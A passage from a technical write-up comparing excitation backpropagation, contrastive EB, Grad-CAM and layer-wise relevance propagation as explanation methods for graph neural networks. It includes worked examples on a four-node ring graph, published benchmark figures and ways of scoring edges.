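Zhang and colleagues stop propagating the probabilities at a convolutional layer, before they reach the pixels, because their networks subtract the average colour from each image, which can make pixel values negative. Pope and colleagues continue to the input features of the nodes. This is safe for their graphs of objects in photographs, because the features come from the final pooling layer of an image network and are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Indicators of atom type or hybridisation are never negative either, but features such as formal charge can be, and features standardised to a mean of zero often are.

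A single negative input can spoil the whole distribution. With inputs of 1 and −0.9 and two weights of 1, the rule assigns them "probabilities" of 10 and −9. There are several ways around this:

- Stopping at the first hidden layer avoids the problem. The scores still belong to atoms, but each vector there already contains features of the neighbours.
- *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) sets negative inputs as well as negative weights to zero. A negative feature then never receives any score.
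- Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the rule with the positive part of the product of weight and input. A negative charge with a negative weight then counts as evidence for the class, as it should.
- For inputs of either sign, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* lists a rule that shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The shares do not depend on the inputs at all, so in the first layer of a GCN an atom would divide its relevance among its neighbours in the same way whatever elements they were.

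Taking the positive part of the product requires the single-step form of the layer. In the two-step form, positive and negative values of a feature can cancel in the neighbourhood average before the perceptron's weights are applied.

Hidden layers can also have negative values if the network uses an activation function other than ReLU. For functions with a minimum value λ, Zhang and colleagues shift the activations so that they start at zero. Their formula adds λ but should subtract it. For tanh, whose minimum is −1, adding λ would make every activation zero or negative. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), Bargal, Zunino and colleagues extended the method to networks that process video. They avoided negative activations by replacing tanh with ReLU, and reported similar performance on their tasks.

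Biases receive no probability. If a unit's activation comes mostly from a positive bias, its inputs still share all of its probability, and if no input raised its activation, that probability is lost. Pope and colleagues' equations for the graph layers have no biases, but many GCN implementations add them. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends training the network with zero or negative biases.

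Edges, like weights, can be negative, and the equations require V to have no negative entries. Graphs of bonds or citations meet this requirement, but in a network of brain regions, an edge may be a negative correlation. The neighbourhood averages can then fall below zero even when every feature is positive. Ignoring negative edges would be wrong, because a negative edge followed by a negative weight raises the next layer's value. The single-step form can handle this case if it keeps the positive part of V(n,m) · W(l,k,j) instead of clipping each factor separately.

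### Why the total is always one

The probabilities that leave a unit add up to one. Summing P(j) over a whole layer therefore gives

Σ over j of P(j) = Σ over i of P(i) · Σ over j of P(j | i) = Σ over i of P(i)

Unless probability is lost, each layer has the same total as the layer above it, starting from one at the chosen class. In a GCN without biases and with non-negative input features, probability can be lost only at the top, where the chosen class may have no positive weight on any active feature, which leaves its map blank. None is lost lower down because every unit the walker reaches there is active, and an active unit without a bias must have at least one input that raises it.

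In all other cases EB distributes a total probability of one, however confident the network is. Multiplying all of the classifier's weights by ten would raise a two-class network's prediction from 60% to 98% but leave the EB map unchanged. Raw Grad-CAM scores would grow tenfold, although normalising them would remove this difference.

EB also ignores the amount of evidence against the class. Suppose two molecules have the same last-layer values for every feature that favours "toxic", but the second also has features that count against it. The second molecule's class score is lower and may even be negative, yet EB passes the same probabilities to the last layer in both molecules.

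For each molecule, Pope and colleagues scale the maps of the two classes together so that all the scores add up to one. Both EB maps have the same total before scaling (unless one is blank), so each class receives exactly half of the final total, whether the network was nearly undecided or almost certain.

Most other relevance propagation methods start from the class score. For instance, in the graph version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that Baldassarre and Azizpour used, the relevance in each layer adds up to the network's output, so a weak prediction has a small total relevance.

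### Contrastive excitation backpropagation

An image network may use many of the same features to recognize several kinds of animal. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the EB map that Zhang and colleagues computed for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. They invented contrastive EB (c-EB) to remove what is not specific to the class. It adds a "non-elephant" unit, called the dual unit, whose weights are those of the elephant unit with the signs reversed. The c-EB map is the map for "elephant" minus the map for "non-elephant", with negative results set to zero.

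In a GCN, let w⁻(c,k) be the size of a negative weight, or zero if the weight is positive. The class score, apart from any bias, is then the difference between the evidence for the class, A, and the evidence against it, B:

A = Σ over k of e(k) · w⁺(c,k)

B = Σ over k of e(k) · w⁻(c,k)

The class unit sends feature k the probability e(k) · w⁺(c,k) / A, and the dual unit sends it e(k) · w⁻(c,k) / B. Subtracting gives the signal at the pooled features:

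d(k) = e(k) · [ w⁺(c,k) / A − w⁻(c,k) / B ]

Below this point both walks follow the same rules, because the step probabilities depend only on the activations and weights and not on where the walk began. If the matrix T describes all the remaining steps, the two maps are pT and p̄T, where p and p̄ are the probabilities at the pooled features. Their difference is

pT − p̄T = (p − p̄)T = dT

One backward pass starting from d therefore gives the same result as two passes and a subtraction. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* subtracts at a designated contrast layer and then propagates the result as usual. Because propagation is linear, the choice of layer makes no difference as long as the negative values are kept until the end. Removing them directly after the classifier would undo the contrast. No feature has both a positive and a negative weight for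 the same class, so only the positive terms of d would remain, and these are the signal of ordinary EB.

At the last layer, c-EB resembles CAM. Before the negative scores are cut, atom n has

| Method | Score of atom n from its last-layer vector |
|---|---|
| CAM | Σ over k of F(L,k,n) · [ w⁺(c,k) − w⁻(c,k) ] |
| EB | (1/N) · Σ over k of F(L,k,n) · w⁺(c,k) / A |
| c-EB | (1/N) · Σ over k of F(L,k,n) · [ w⁺(c,k) / A − w⁻(c,k) / B ] |

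Excitation backpropagation (EB) is class activation mapping (CAM) without the negative weights, scaled to a total of one. Contrastive EB (c-EB) restores the negative weights, but scales the evidence for the class and the evidence against it to equal totals. If the class score is zero, the two totals are already equal before scaling, so the c-EB map is proportional to the CAM map. If the evidence for the class totals 10 and the evidence against it totals 0.1, c-EB gives the evidence against the class 100 times the relative weight it has in the network, and a feature that hardly affected the prediction can remove an atom from the map.

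Zhang and colleagues write that a c-EB map always has some positive part unless the two maps are identical, but their convention for a zero denominator creates an exception. If no active feature has a positive weight, the class unit passes on no signal, so only the negative half remains and the c-EB map is blank. If no active feature has a negative weight, the dual unit passes on no signal and c-EB is the same as EB.

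The network's own class "non-toxic" has separate weights from the dual of "toxic". Adding the same number to both classes' weights for a feature changes no predicted probability, as in the case of Grad-CAM, but it changes the EB and c-EB maps. Adding a large enough number to every weight makes all of them positive, and the contrast disappears although the predictions stay the same. Starting from the difference between the two classes' weights would avoid this. The dual of either class would then be the other class, and no atom could have a positive c-EB score for both.

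Contrast can lower a map's score on a localisation test. Bargal and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring point in a video frame fell on the person performing an action. Their version of EB for video succeeded in 61.5% of cases and the contrastive version (c-EB) in 39.1%. They attribute the gap to c-EB highlighting what is unique to the action, such as the waves in surfing or the hoop in a basketball dunk, rather than the person, who is present in almost every action in the data. A map passes this test if its highest-scoring point is on the person, whether or not the network needed the person to recognise the action.

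### EB as a rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP allows several rules for passing relevance down. One family, the αβ rule, treats inputs that raise a unit separately from inputs that lower it:

R(j) = Σ over i of [ α · a(j) · w⁺(j,i) / Σ over j′ of a(j′) · w⁺(j′,i) − β · a(j) · w⁻(j,i) / Σ over j′ of a(j′) · w⁻(j′,i) ] · R(i)

R is the relevance, and α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second fraction disappears, leaving EB's rule with R in place of P. Researchers also call this the z+ rule. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes EB's computation as "highly similar" to the z+ rule. For non-negative activations, the two propagate identically and differ only in their starting value. LRP usually starts with the class score y(c), so its scores are y(c) times the EB scores. If the class score is positive, the normalised maps are the same. If it is negative,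 every LRP score is negative or zero, while EB still gives a positive map.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the αβ rule preserves total relevance only if every unit has both positive and negative contributions. The neighbourhood averaging in a GCN has no negative contributions, so with α = 2 and β = 1, another common choice, each averaging step would double the relevance. The z+ rule doesn't have this problem because it needs only positive contributions.

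The z+ rule can also be justified without random walks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* derives it by taking an active unit whose bias is zero or negative and reducing all the inputs that raise its activation, in the same proportion, until the unit just switches off. Each input's share of the decrease is a(j) · w⁺(j,i) divided by the sum of these products, as in EB. The argument is exact for a single unit, but repeating it through several layers requires treating certain quantities as constant when they are only approximately so.

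### The basic LRP rule and gradient times input

The basic LRP rule keeps the signs of the weights:

R(j) = Σ over i of [ a(j) · w(j,i) / Σ over j′ of a(j′) · w(j′,i) ] · R(i)

In a ReLU network without biases this gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient, a result that Sixt and colleagues cite from several earlier papers. To see why, let g(i) be the gradient of the class score with respect to unit i, and suppose that R(i) = a(i) · g(i). This is true at the top, where the relevance is y(c) and the gradient is 1. If unit i is active, the denominator is a(i), which cancels, and if it is inactive, its relevance is zero. So

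R(j) = a(j) · Σ over active i of w(j,i) · g(i) = a(j) · g(j)

by the chain rule, and the same relation is true one layer down. Summed over the features of a node, these scores are the HiResCAM products at the input layer, and over the whole graph they add up to the class score.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the z+ rule can similarly be computed as a modified gradient times input, and notes that the rule has no parameter to tune and needs no small constant to keep the division stable. Without biases, the modification drops the negative weights and multiplies the positive weights into unit i by a(i) / Σ over j of a(j) · w⁺(j,i). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and is small when negatively weighted inputs cancel most of the positive input to the unit.

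If a unit receives 5 from one input and −4 from another, the basic rule passes 500% of the unit's relevance to the first and −400% to the second, while EB passes 100% to the first. EB's scores thus stay between 0 and 1 and never depend on large numbers cancelling. However, EB cannot trace evidence through two negative weights. An atom's feature raises the class score if it weakens a unit that counts against the class. The basic rule gives the feature positive relevance for this as long as the weakened unit is still active, but EB gives it none along that path. Sixt and colleagues also show that stacking many layers of non-negative step probabilities makes the map depend less and less on the chosen class.

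With average pooling and a linear classifier, Grad-CAM's last-layer score, before negative values are set to zero, equals the score from the basic rule stopped at that layer. Grad-CAM therefore counts evidence against the class, unlike EB.

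## Where the two methods disagree: a worked example

Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation (EB) treat evidence against a class differently, and they normally score different layers. Comparing both maps at the last layer isolates the difference in how they treat this evidence. A four-node ring, small enough to work through by hand, then shows the effect of scoring different layers.

Every network below has average pooling, a linear classifier and no biases. The formulas omit the class and layer indices because the example uses only one class and the last layer.

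### Both methods at the last layer

Each node's last-layer vector can contain evidence for the class, s⁺, and evidence against it, s⁻:

s⁺(n) = Σ over k of w⁺(k) · F(k,n)

s⁻(n) = Σ over k of w⁻(k) · F(k,n)

As before, w⁺ and w⁻ are the sizes of the classifier's positive and negative weights. Apart from constant factors, the two maps are

Grad-CAM(n) = ReLU( s⁺(n) − s⁻(n) )

EB(n) = s⁺(n)

At each node, Grad-CAM subtracts the evidence against the class from the evidence for it, then sets negative results to zero. EB removes the negative weights first, so it has nothing to subtract. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) sorts gradient-based heat maps by how they combine the features at each position. For networks with average pooling, it describes CAM and Grad-CAM as summing first, then discarding negative results. One of the paper's own methods discards negative terms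 first, as EB does, but then takes the length of the remaining vector instead of the sum.

At each node, the gap between the two maps is

EB(n) − Grad-CAM(n) = min( s⁺(n), s⁻(n) )

They agree at any node whose evidence all points the same way, and they differ most at nodes with strong evidence on both sides.

Contrastive EB (c-EB) is CAM with its positive and negative parts each scaled to a total of one. In the same notation, and before the final cut at zero,

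c-EB(n) = s⁺(n) / Σ over m of s⁺(m) − s⁻(n) / Σ over m of s⁻(m)

A node gets a positive Grad-CAM score if it contributes more evidence for the class than against it. It gets a positive c-EB score if its share of the total evidence for the class exceeds its share of the total evidence against the class. When the class score is positive, the c-EB condition is stricter, so every node that c-EB highlights at this layer also has a positive Grad-CAM score. When the class score is negative, the Grad-CAM condition is stricter.

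Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this scaling on photographs that contained a small target object and another kind of object. They counted how often a map's highest point fell on the target. Contrast raised EB's success rate from 60.4% to 72.3%. It left CAM's at 61.9%, because the CAM map for the opposite class is the same map with the signs reversed, so subtracting it only doubles every score.

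Removing EB's division at each unit lowered the success rate of the contrastive map to 41.6%. Scaling the two finished maps to equal totals before subtracting them raised it only to 58.1%. The scaled variant is identical to c-EB at the last layer of a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, so its lower success rate must come from the layers below, where c-EB rescales at every unit.

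### A ring of four nodes

Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a ring, so node 4 is also a neighbour of node 1. Every node has degree 3, counting its connection to itself, so every non-zero entry of V is 1/3. The network has one graph layer, whose weight matrix is the identity. The layer therefore replaces each feature with its average over the node and its two neighbours.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
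|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Last-layer vector | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both pooled features are 0.75, and only the classifier's weights differ between the first two cases. In a network this simple, the drop in the class score when a node's input features are set to zero provides a reference for the heat maps. In the first two cases, the drops for the four nodes add up exactly to the class score.

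### Case A: evidence against the class

Let the classifier's weights be 2 and −1, which gives a class score of 0.75.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| EB, last layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| EB, input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c-EB, input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in class score after zeroing features | 1.50 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

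Node 3 lowers the class score, and zeroing its features would double that score, but none of the maps show this. In the EB and c-EB maps at the input, node 3 looks the same as the two empty nodes.

Before the cut at zero, node 3 scores −0.25 in Grad-CAM and −1 in c-EB. Plain EB produces no negative scores. The c-EB score exaggerates node 3's importance. Node 3 affects the class score half as much as node 1 does, but c-EB gives the two nodes equal and opposite scores because it scales the evidence for and against the class to the same total.

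Both methods can show the missing evidence in a second map. For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradients before averaging them, which here leaves only node 3, with a score of 0.25. The EB map for the opposite class puts all its probability on node 3. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU in their main method partly because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object and located it less well. That is a good reason for finding objects in photographs, but it matters less for explaining a class score.

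### Case B: credit for empty nodes

Now let both weights be positive, 2 and 1. The class score is 2.25, and scaling every map to a total of one gives

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| EB, last layer | 2/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| EB, input | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Share of class score lost after zeroing features | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

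Grad-CAM ranks the two empty nodes first, because each lies between nodes 1 and 3 and collects both features. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* criticises CAM for assuming that last-layer vectors reflect the importance of the inputs, and in the ring they do not. EB at the input exactly matches the effect of zeroing, as does c-EB, which is the same as EB when no weight is negative.

Stopping EB at the last layer gives the same map as Grad-CAM, so the disagreement here comes entirely from the choice of layer. Applying Grad-CAM to the input features would also give 2/3, 0, 1/3 and 0.

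Grad-CAM is unlikely to score the input as well in a trained network. On the ring, each feature has the same meaning in every layer, so one weight per feature is enough. Rebuffi and colleagues found that in image networks, features closer to the input distinguish less between classes. They argue that averaging the gradients over positions removes the class information that remains there, which makes the Grad-CAM maps from certain earlier layers meaningless.

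In image networks, EB is less sensitive to the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues compared c-EB maps from three layers of one network and found that accuracy dropped only slightly at the last of the three, mainly because the map there is coarse.

Adding more identity layers to the ring changes the Grad-CAM map considerably:

| Grad-CAM, last layer | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
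| One layer | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Three layers | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM ranks the empty nodes first with one layer, last with two and first again with three, while its scores approach 0.25 at every node as layers are added. The EB map and the effect of zeroing stay at 2/3, 0, 1/3 and 0 for any number of layers. This example is easy for EB because the identity weights never mix the features and each feature comes from a single node.

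### Zeroing a node and deleting it

Zeroing the features of node 2 changes nothing, because they are already zero. The node still affects the class score, however. Its last-layer vector holds a third of each feature from nodes 1 and 3, and in a deeper network it would also relay these features to other nodes. The effect of "removing" node 2 in case B therefore depends on what the removal involves:

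| Change to node 2 | New class score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set its input features to zero | 2.25 | 0 |
| Set its last-layer vector to zero and still average over four nodes | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| Leave its last-layer vector out and average over three nodes | 2.00 | −0.25 |
| Delete it from the graph and recompute V | 2.72 | +0.47 |

Before scaling, the Grad-CAM score of node 2 is 0.75, which is exactly how much the class score falls when the node's last-layer vector is set to zero. Its EB score is 0, and setting its input features to zero leaves the class score unchanged. Each map is correct for one kind of removal, but neither predicts that deleting the node raises the class score.

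Deletion raises the score partly because the average now covers three nodes, and partly because nodes 1 and 3 lose a neighbour, which increases the entries of V that carry their features. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for edges. Deleting an edge makes the network recompute degrees and normalisation, while silencing the messages along it leaves the graph's structure intact. The two results differ only because deletion changes the weights of the surviving messages. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN) that sums neighbours' features without dividing by degree, the two operations give the same result.

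Deleting node 1 instead lowers the class score by 1.10. Deleting node 3 raises it by 0.05, even though node 3's feature counts for the class, because the remaining nodes carry more of node 1's feature on average, and this slightly outweighs the loss of node 3's. Deletion thus ranks node 1 first, node 3 second and the empty nodes last. EB gives the same order, but Grad-CAM puts the empty nodes first.

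*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that a network trained on graphs with many edges per node may become unstable on graphs with far fewer. Many edges may also matter only through their effect on normalisation. Zeroing a node's features avoids this problem, but it tests only those features, not the node's role in connecting others.

### Case C: evidence that cancels at the classifier

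Suppose the ring has a third input feature, with the value 3 at node 2 and 0 elsewhere. The graph layer adds this feature to both of its output features with a weight of 1. The last-layer vectors become (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and both pooled features are 1.5. With classifier weights of 1 and −1, the class score is 0.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
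| EB, input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| c-EB, input | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in class score after zeroing features | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

The third feature raises the evidence for the class and the evidence against it by the same amount, so it has no net effect. EB counts only the evidence for the class and gives node 2 half of the credit. Grad-CAM gives it none, and so does c-EB, which was meant to correct this kind of error.

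The correction works here because the two weights have the same size. Changing them to 2 and −1 raises the class score to 1.5, and zeroing the features of node 2 now lowers it by 0.75, half of the total. Grad-CAM now gives the nodes 0.75, 0.50, 0 and 0.25, but the c-EB map does not change and still gives node 2 zero. When only one last-layer feature raises the class score and only one lowers it, the sizes of their weights do not affect the c-EB map.

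### Case D: evidence that cancels inside the network

Contrast can't correct for cancellation in earlier layers. In a modified ring, node 2 has a third and a fourth feature, both with the value 3. The graph layer adds the third feature to its first output and subtracts the fourth from it. It uses neither for its second output. The two features cancel, so the last-layer vectors are the same as in the original ring. The classifier's weights are again 1 and −1.

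Zeroing the features of node 2 has no effect. Grad-CAM gives the node a score of zero because the cancellation has already happened by the last layer. EB ignores the negative weight in the graph layer, so the third feature still receives probability, and the EB map for nodes 1 to 4 is 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. The c-EB map is identical once negative values are set to zero, because the opposite class sends all its probability to node 3 and subtracting its map leaves the score of node 2 unchanged.

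Therefore, none of the three methods is the most accurate in every case. Grad-CAM accounts for all cancellation up to the last layer but can credit the wrong node. Excitation backpropagation (EB) traces features back to the nodes they came from but can credit features that had no net effect. Contrastive EB corrects some of these errors, but when the weights are unequal, it can hide a node that mattered.

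### Scores for a class that is absent

EB's fixed total matters most when the evidence for a class is weak. In case A, reducing the feature of node 1 from 3 to 0.3 lowers the class score from 0.75 to −0.6. EB and c-EB still give node 1 a score of 1. Grad-CAM's score for node 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and its scores for all other nodes are zero. Dividing each map by its largest score would hide this difference.

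The difference affects tests on photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a class if the highest score in its map was below a threshold, and counted a correct rejection as a success. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.6% of cases and c-EB in 60.3%. They noted that c-EB highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network had predicted but were not in the picture. A map with a fixed total is poorly suited to this test because its highest score depends on how concentrated the map is as well as on the evidence.

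Zhang and colleagues told each method which object to find, so rejection did not affect the results. On the same collection of photographs, COCO, c-EB succeeded in 53.8% of cases, plain EB in 43.6% and CAM in 41.6%. The network was GoogLeNet, which has the architecture that CAM requires.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 70.9% for c-EB. But c-EB is probably the wrong version of EB for this task, because it tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. In a box-drawing test by Zhang and colleagues, on a different network, the error rate was 57.0% for c-EB, 48.1% for CAM and 38.7% for plain EB.

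Comparison with occlusion is closer to a test of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much the class score changed, and compared those changes with each map's ranking of the patches. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.220 for c-EB, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two scores are much closer to each other than to 1. These results also come from image networks, not graph networks.

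### Architecture and cost

Grad-CAM needs only gradients, whereas EB needs non-negative activations and a separate backward rule for each type of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that c-EB worked only for image classifiers, which is no longer true.

Applying existing image code to a GCN can produce a wrong map without warning. Facebook Research's implementation replaces the backward rules for convolutions, linear layers, average pooling and skip connections, and passes scores unchanged through batch normalisation. It has no rule for averaging over graph neighbours. If the averaging step used the ordinary gradient in case A, the map would be 3/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 2/9 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The scores would still add up to one, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

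Grad-CAM also takes less computation, since its backward pass stops at the chosen layer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that EB takes about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation, because of the extra forward step in each layer. They usually stop EB at an intermediate layer to save time. The Facebook Research code for c-EB runs the whole network forward and backward twice, although one pass through the lower layers is enough.

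In the molecule networks of Pope and colleagues, the three graph layers have 173,440 weights. After the forward pass, last-layer Grad-CAM takes 512 multiplications per atom, one for each feature. Excitation backpropagation uses every graph-layer weight twice per atom, or about 347,000 multiplications before counting the averaging over neighbours. Both amounts are negligible for a single molecule on a modern computer, so computation is a reason to prefer Grad-CAM only for very large graphs or collections of graphs.

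| | Grad-CAM at the last layer | EB at the input | c-EB at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Nodes whose last-layer vectors favour the class | Nodes whose input features led to evidence for the class | As for EB, minus the map for the opposite class |
| Sign | Sets negative totals to zero; negated gradients show evidence against the class | Ignores evidence against the class | Subtracts evidence against the class, then sets negative totals to zero |
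| Cancellation | Includes all cancellation up to the last layer and at the classifier | Includes none | Includes cancellation at the classifier, after scaling both sides to equal totals |
| Scale | Grows with the classifier's weights and the last-layer features | Total of one, unless probability is lost | Total of zero before the cut, if both maps have a total of one |
| Architecture | Gradients at the last graph layer; most reliable with average pooling | Non-negative activations and a backward rule for every layer | As for EB, plus a final layer whose weights can change sign |
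| Cost after the forward pass | Backward pass to the last graph layer only | About twice an ordinary backward pass | Slightly more than EB, or about double in code that repeats the full pass |

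## From node scores to edges and paths

Pope and colleagues score only nodes in their graph versions of Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation (EB). *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly lists Grad-CAM as a method for nodes and node features, but plain gradients as a method for edges too. Finding out which edges mattered, such as chemical bonds or citations, requires choosing how to get edge scores from the method. Different choices can even change whether an edge counts for or against the class.

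### Combining the scores of two nodes

The easiest way to score an edge is to add the scores of its two end nodes. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) did this with Grad-CAM in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. They describe the method for a network in which every node sends its neighbours a message, its feature vector multiplied by a learned matrix. They computed a Grad-CAM score for each message, with gradients averaged over all nodes as usual, and scored each edge by adding the scores of the two messages that cross it. Because a node sends the same message to all its neighbours, this amounts to adding two node scores.

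They built an edge version of gradient maps in the same way. They also adapted LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses to altered inputs. Their version weakens the messages on random sets of edges, records the outputs and fits a linear regression, whose coefficients become the edge scores.

| | Benzene-ring bonds found | Edges of planted "houses" found | Effect of removing top edges in Cora |
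|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| Gradient map | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The first network predicted whether a molecule is aromatic. The other two classified individual nodes, one in an artificial graph with small house-shaped patterns and one in the citation graph Cora. The last column shows the summed drop in the output as the five highest-scoring edges are removed one by one.

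Grad-CAM did well on whole molecules but hardly better than chance on single nodes, probably because its averaging can produce the same map for every document in Cora. Benzene rings are also an easy case for scoring a bond by adding the scores of its two atoms, because a ring bond joins two ring atoms and a bond leaving the ring usually joins only one. In biphenyl, the bond linking the two benzene rings would score as highly as the ring bonds, although it belongs to neither ring.

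Multiplying the scores of an edge's two end nodes, or taking the smaller one, would require both nodes to matter. This fails with EB on the four-node ring, where every edge touches a node with empty features and would score zero.

### Edge gradients

Another approach treats the edge itself as an input. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that gradient methods can produce edge scores for any network that accepts edge weights. Suppose the message from node m to node n in layer l has a weight ω, which equals 1 in the real graph. With Z for the values in layer l before the ReLU, the derivative of the class score with respect to this weight is

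C(l, m→n) = V(n,m) · Σ over k of F(l−1,k,m) · Σ over j of W(l,k,j) · ∂y/∂Z(l,j,n)

Adding this over all layers gives the edge gradient, and adding the scores for both directions gives one score for an undirected edge. Unlike the input gradients for nodes, the formula includes the features that the message carries, so an edge that carries only zeros scores zero.

These scores fit together with the node scores. With average pooling, a linear classifier and no biases, the messages that arrive at a node in the last layer have contributions that add up to

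Σ over m of C(L, m→n) = (1/N) · Σ over j of w(c,j) · F(L,j,n)

The last-layer edge gradient is a natural edge version of Grad-CAM because it splits each node's Grad-CAM score, before negative values are set to zero, among the messages that produced it. Similarly, the contributions of the messages that leave a node in the first layer add up to that node's gradient times input.

An edge's gradient depends on what the weight ω changes. The formula above keeps V fixed, but software may insert ω into the adjacency matrix before calculating the degrees. In case B of the ring, where both classifier weights are positive, the gradient of edge 2–3 is 0.25 with V fixed but −0.04 when the degrees change with ω, because strengthening the edge then weakens other messages. Two programs could therefore report an "edge gradient" with opposite signs for the same edge.

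### The flow of EB along an edge

EB needs no extra derivative to score edges. In its averaging pass, the random walker moves from a node's neighbourhood average to one of the nodes that supplied it. The probability of going from n back to m, summed over features, is

flow(l, m→n) = Σ over k of [ V(n,m) · F(l−1,k,m) / F̂(l−1,k,n) ] · p(F̂(l−1,k,n))

Pope and colleagues add these terms to get node probabilities. Keeping them separate would give every edge a score in every layer. If no probability is lost, the scores in a layer sum to one, including those for self-connections. Summing an edge's scores over the layers gives the expected number of times the walker crosses it. This way of scoring edges is a deduction from the method's equations, and apparently no one has published a test of it under the name EB.

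The closest published result is for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose z+ rule is the same as EB's rule. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) also describes LRP as a particle moving randomly from the last layer to the input. It defines the relevance of part of a route as the sum of the relevances of all routes that include it. With the z+ rule and a starting value of one, the relevance of a single step equals the flow above.

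The scores below are for two edges in case A of the ring, where node 3 provides evidence against the class. Edges 1–4 and 3–4 mirror these two edges.

| | Edge 1–2 | Edge 2–3 | Node 1 to itself | Node 3 to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of last-layer Grad-CAM scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Sum of EB input scores | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Edge gradient, V fixed | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| EB flow | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
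| Fall in class score after silencing the messages | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Adding the Grad-CAM scores of its two end nodes gives edge 2–3 a positive score, although the edge lowers the class score. EB flow, like the EB node map, misses the evidence against the class. But it shows that a third of the probability never crosses an edge between different nodes, which the scores of the end nodes can't show. In a network without negative weights or biases, EB flow is the edge gradient divided by the class score.

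### Edge relevance for infections and solubility

In 2019, Baldassarre and Azizpour had already proposed using the intermediate layers, because an explanation of the input features assigns no importance to the edges if they have no features or all have the same ones. They suggested adding up the explanations from several steps of message passing to show the path from an important node to the prediction. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (2019) similarly followed LRP relevance through the hidden layers of a GCN for text.

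In their experiments, Baldassarre and Azizpour gave the edges features and let the network update them, so edges could receive gradients and relevance directly. In the infection task, a sick person infects everyone they have real contact with, except people who are immune, and "virtual" contacts transmit nothing. The network had to predict each person's state after one step. Baldassarre and Azizpour compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) and LRP.

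When a healthy person became infected, both guided backpropagation and LRP highlighted the sick neighbour, but guided backpropagation gave very little importance to the contact between the two people. LRP also gave negative relevance to the person's initial good health. For an immune person who stayed healthy, guided backpropagation highlighted a sick neighbour and did not highlight the immunity, because the gradient for immunity was negative. LRP assigned most of the negative prediction to the immune person.

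The network's architecture also affected the explanations. When a person had two sick neighbours, all three methods found only one of them if the network used max pooling over contacts, but found both if it used sum pooling. However, the sum-pooling network made wrong predictions in some unusual cases.

Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network to predict solubility on about 1,000 organic molecules. LRP gave positive relevance to hydroxyl groups and negative relevance to central carbons and non-polar aromatic rings, which matches known chemistry. They also used the relevance scores to alter one molecule by hand, and the predicted solubility fell as they turned single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and then removed oxygen atoms.

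This evidence comes from chosen examples, without a measured success rate, and it doesn't transfer directly to EB. The LRP formula in the appendix keeps only positive contributions, as EB does, but such a rule can't produce both positive and negative scores from a single output, so the experiments presumably used the ordinary signed rule. The infection features were also coded as −1 and +1, which let "not sick" carry relevance but would violate EB's assumption that inputs are never negative.

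### Scoring walks instead of nodes

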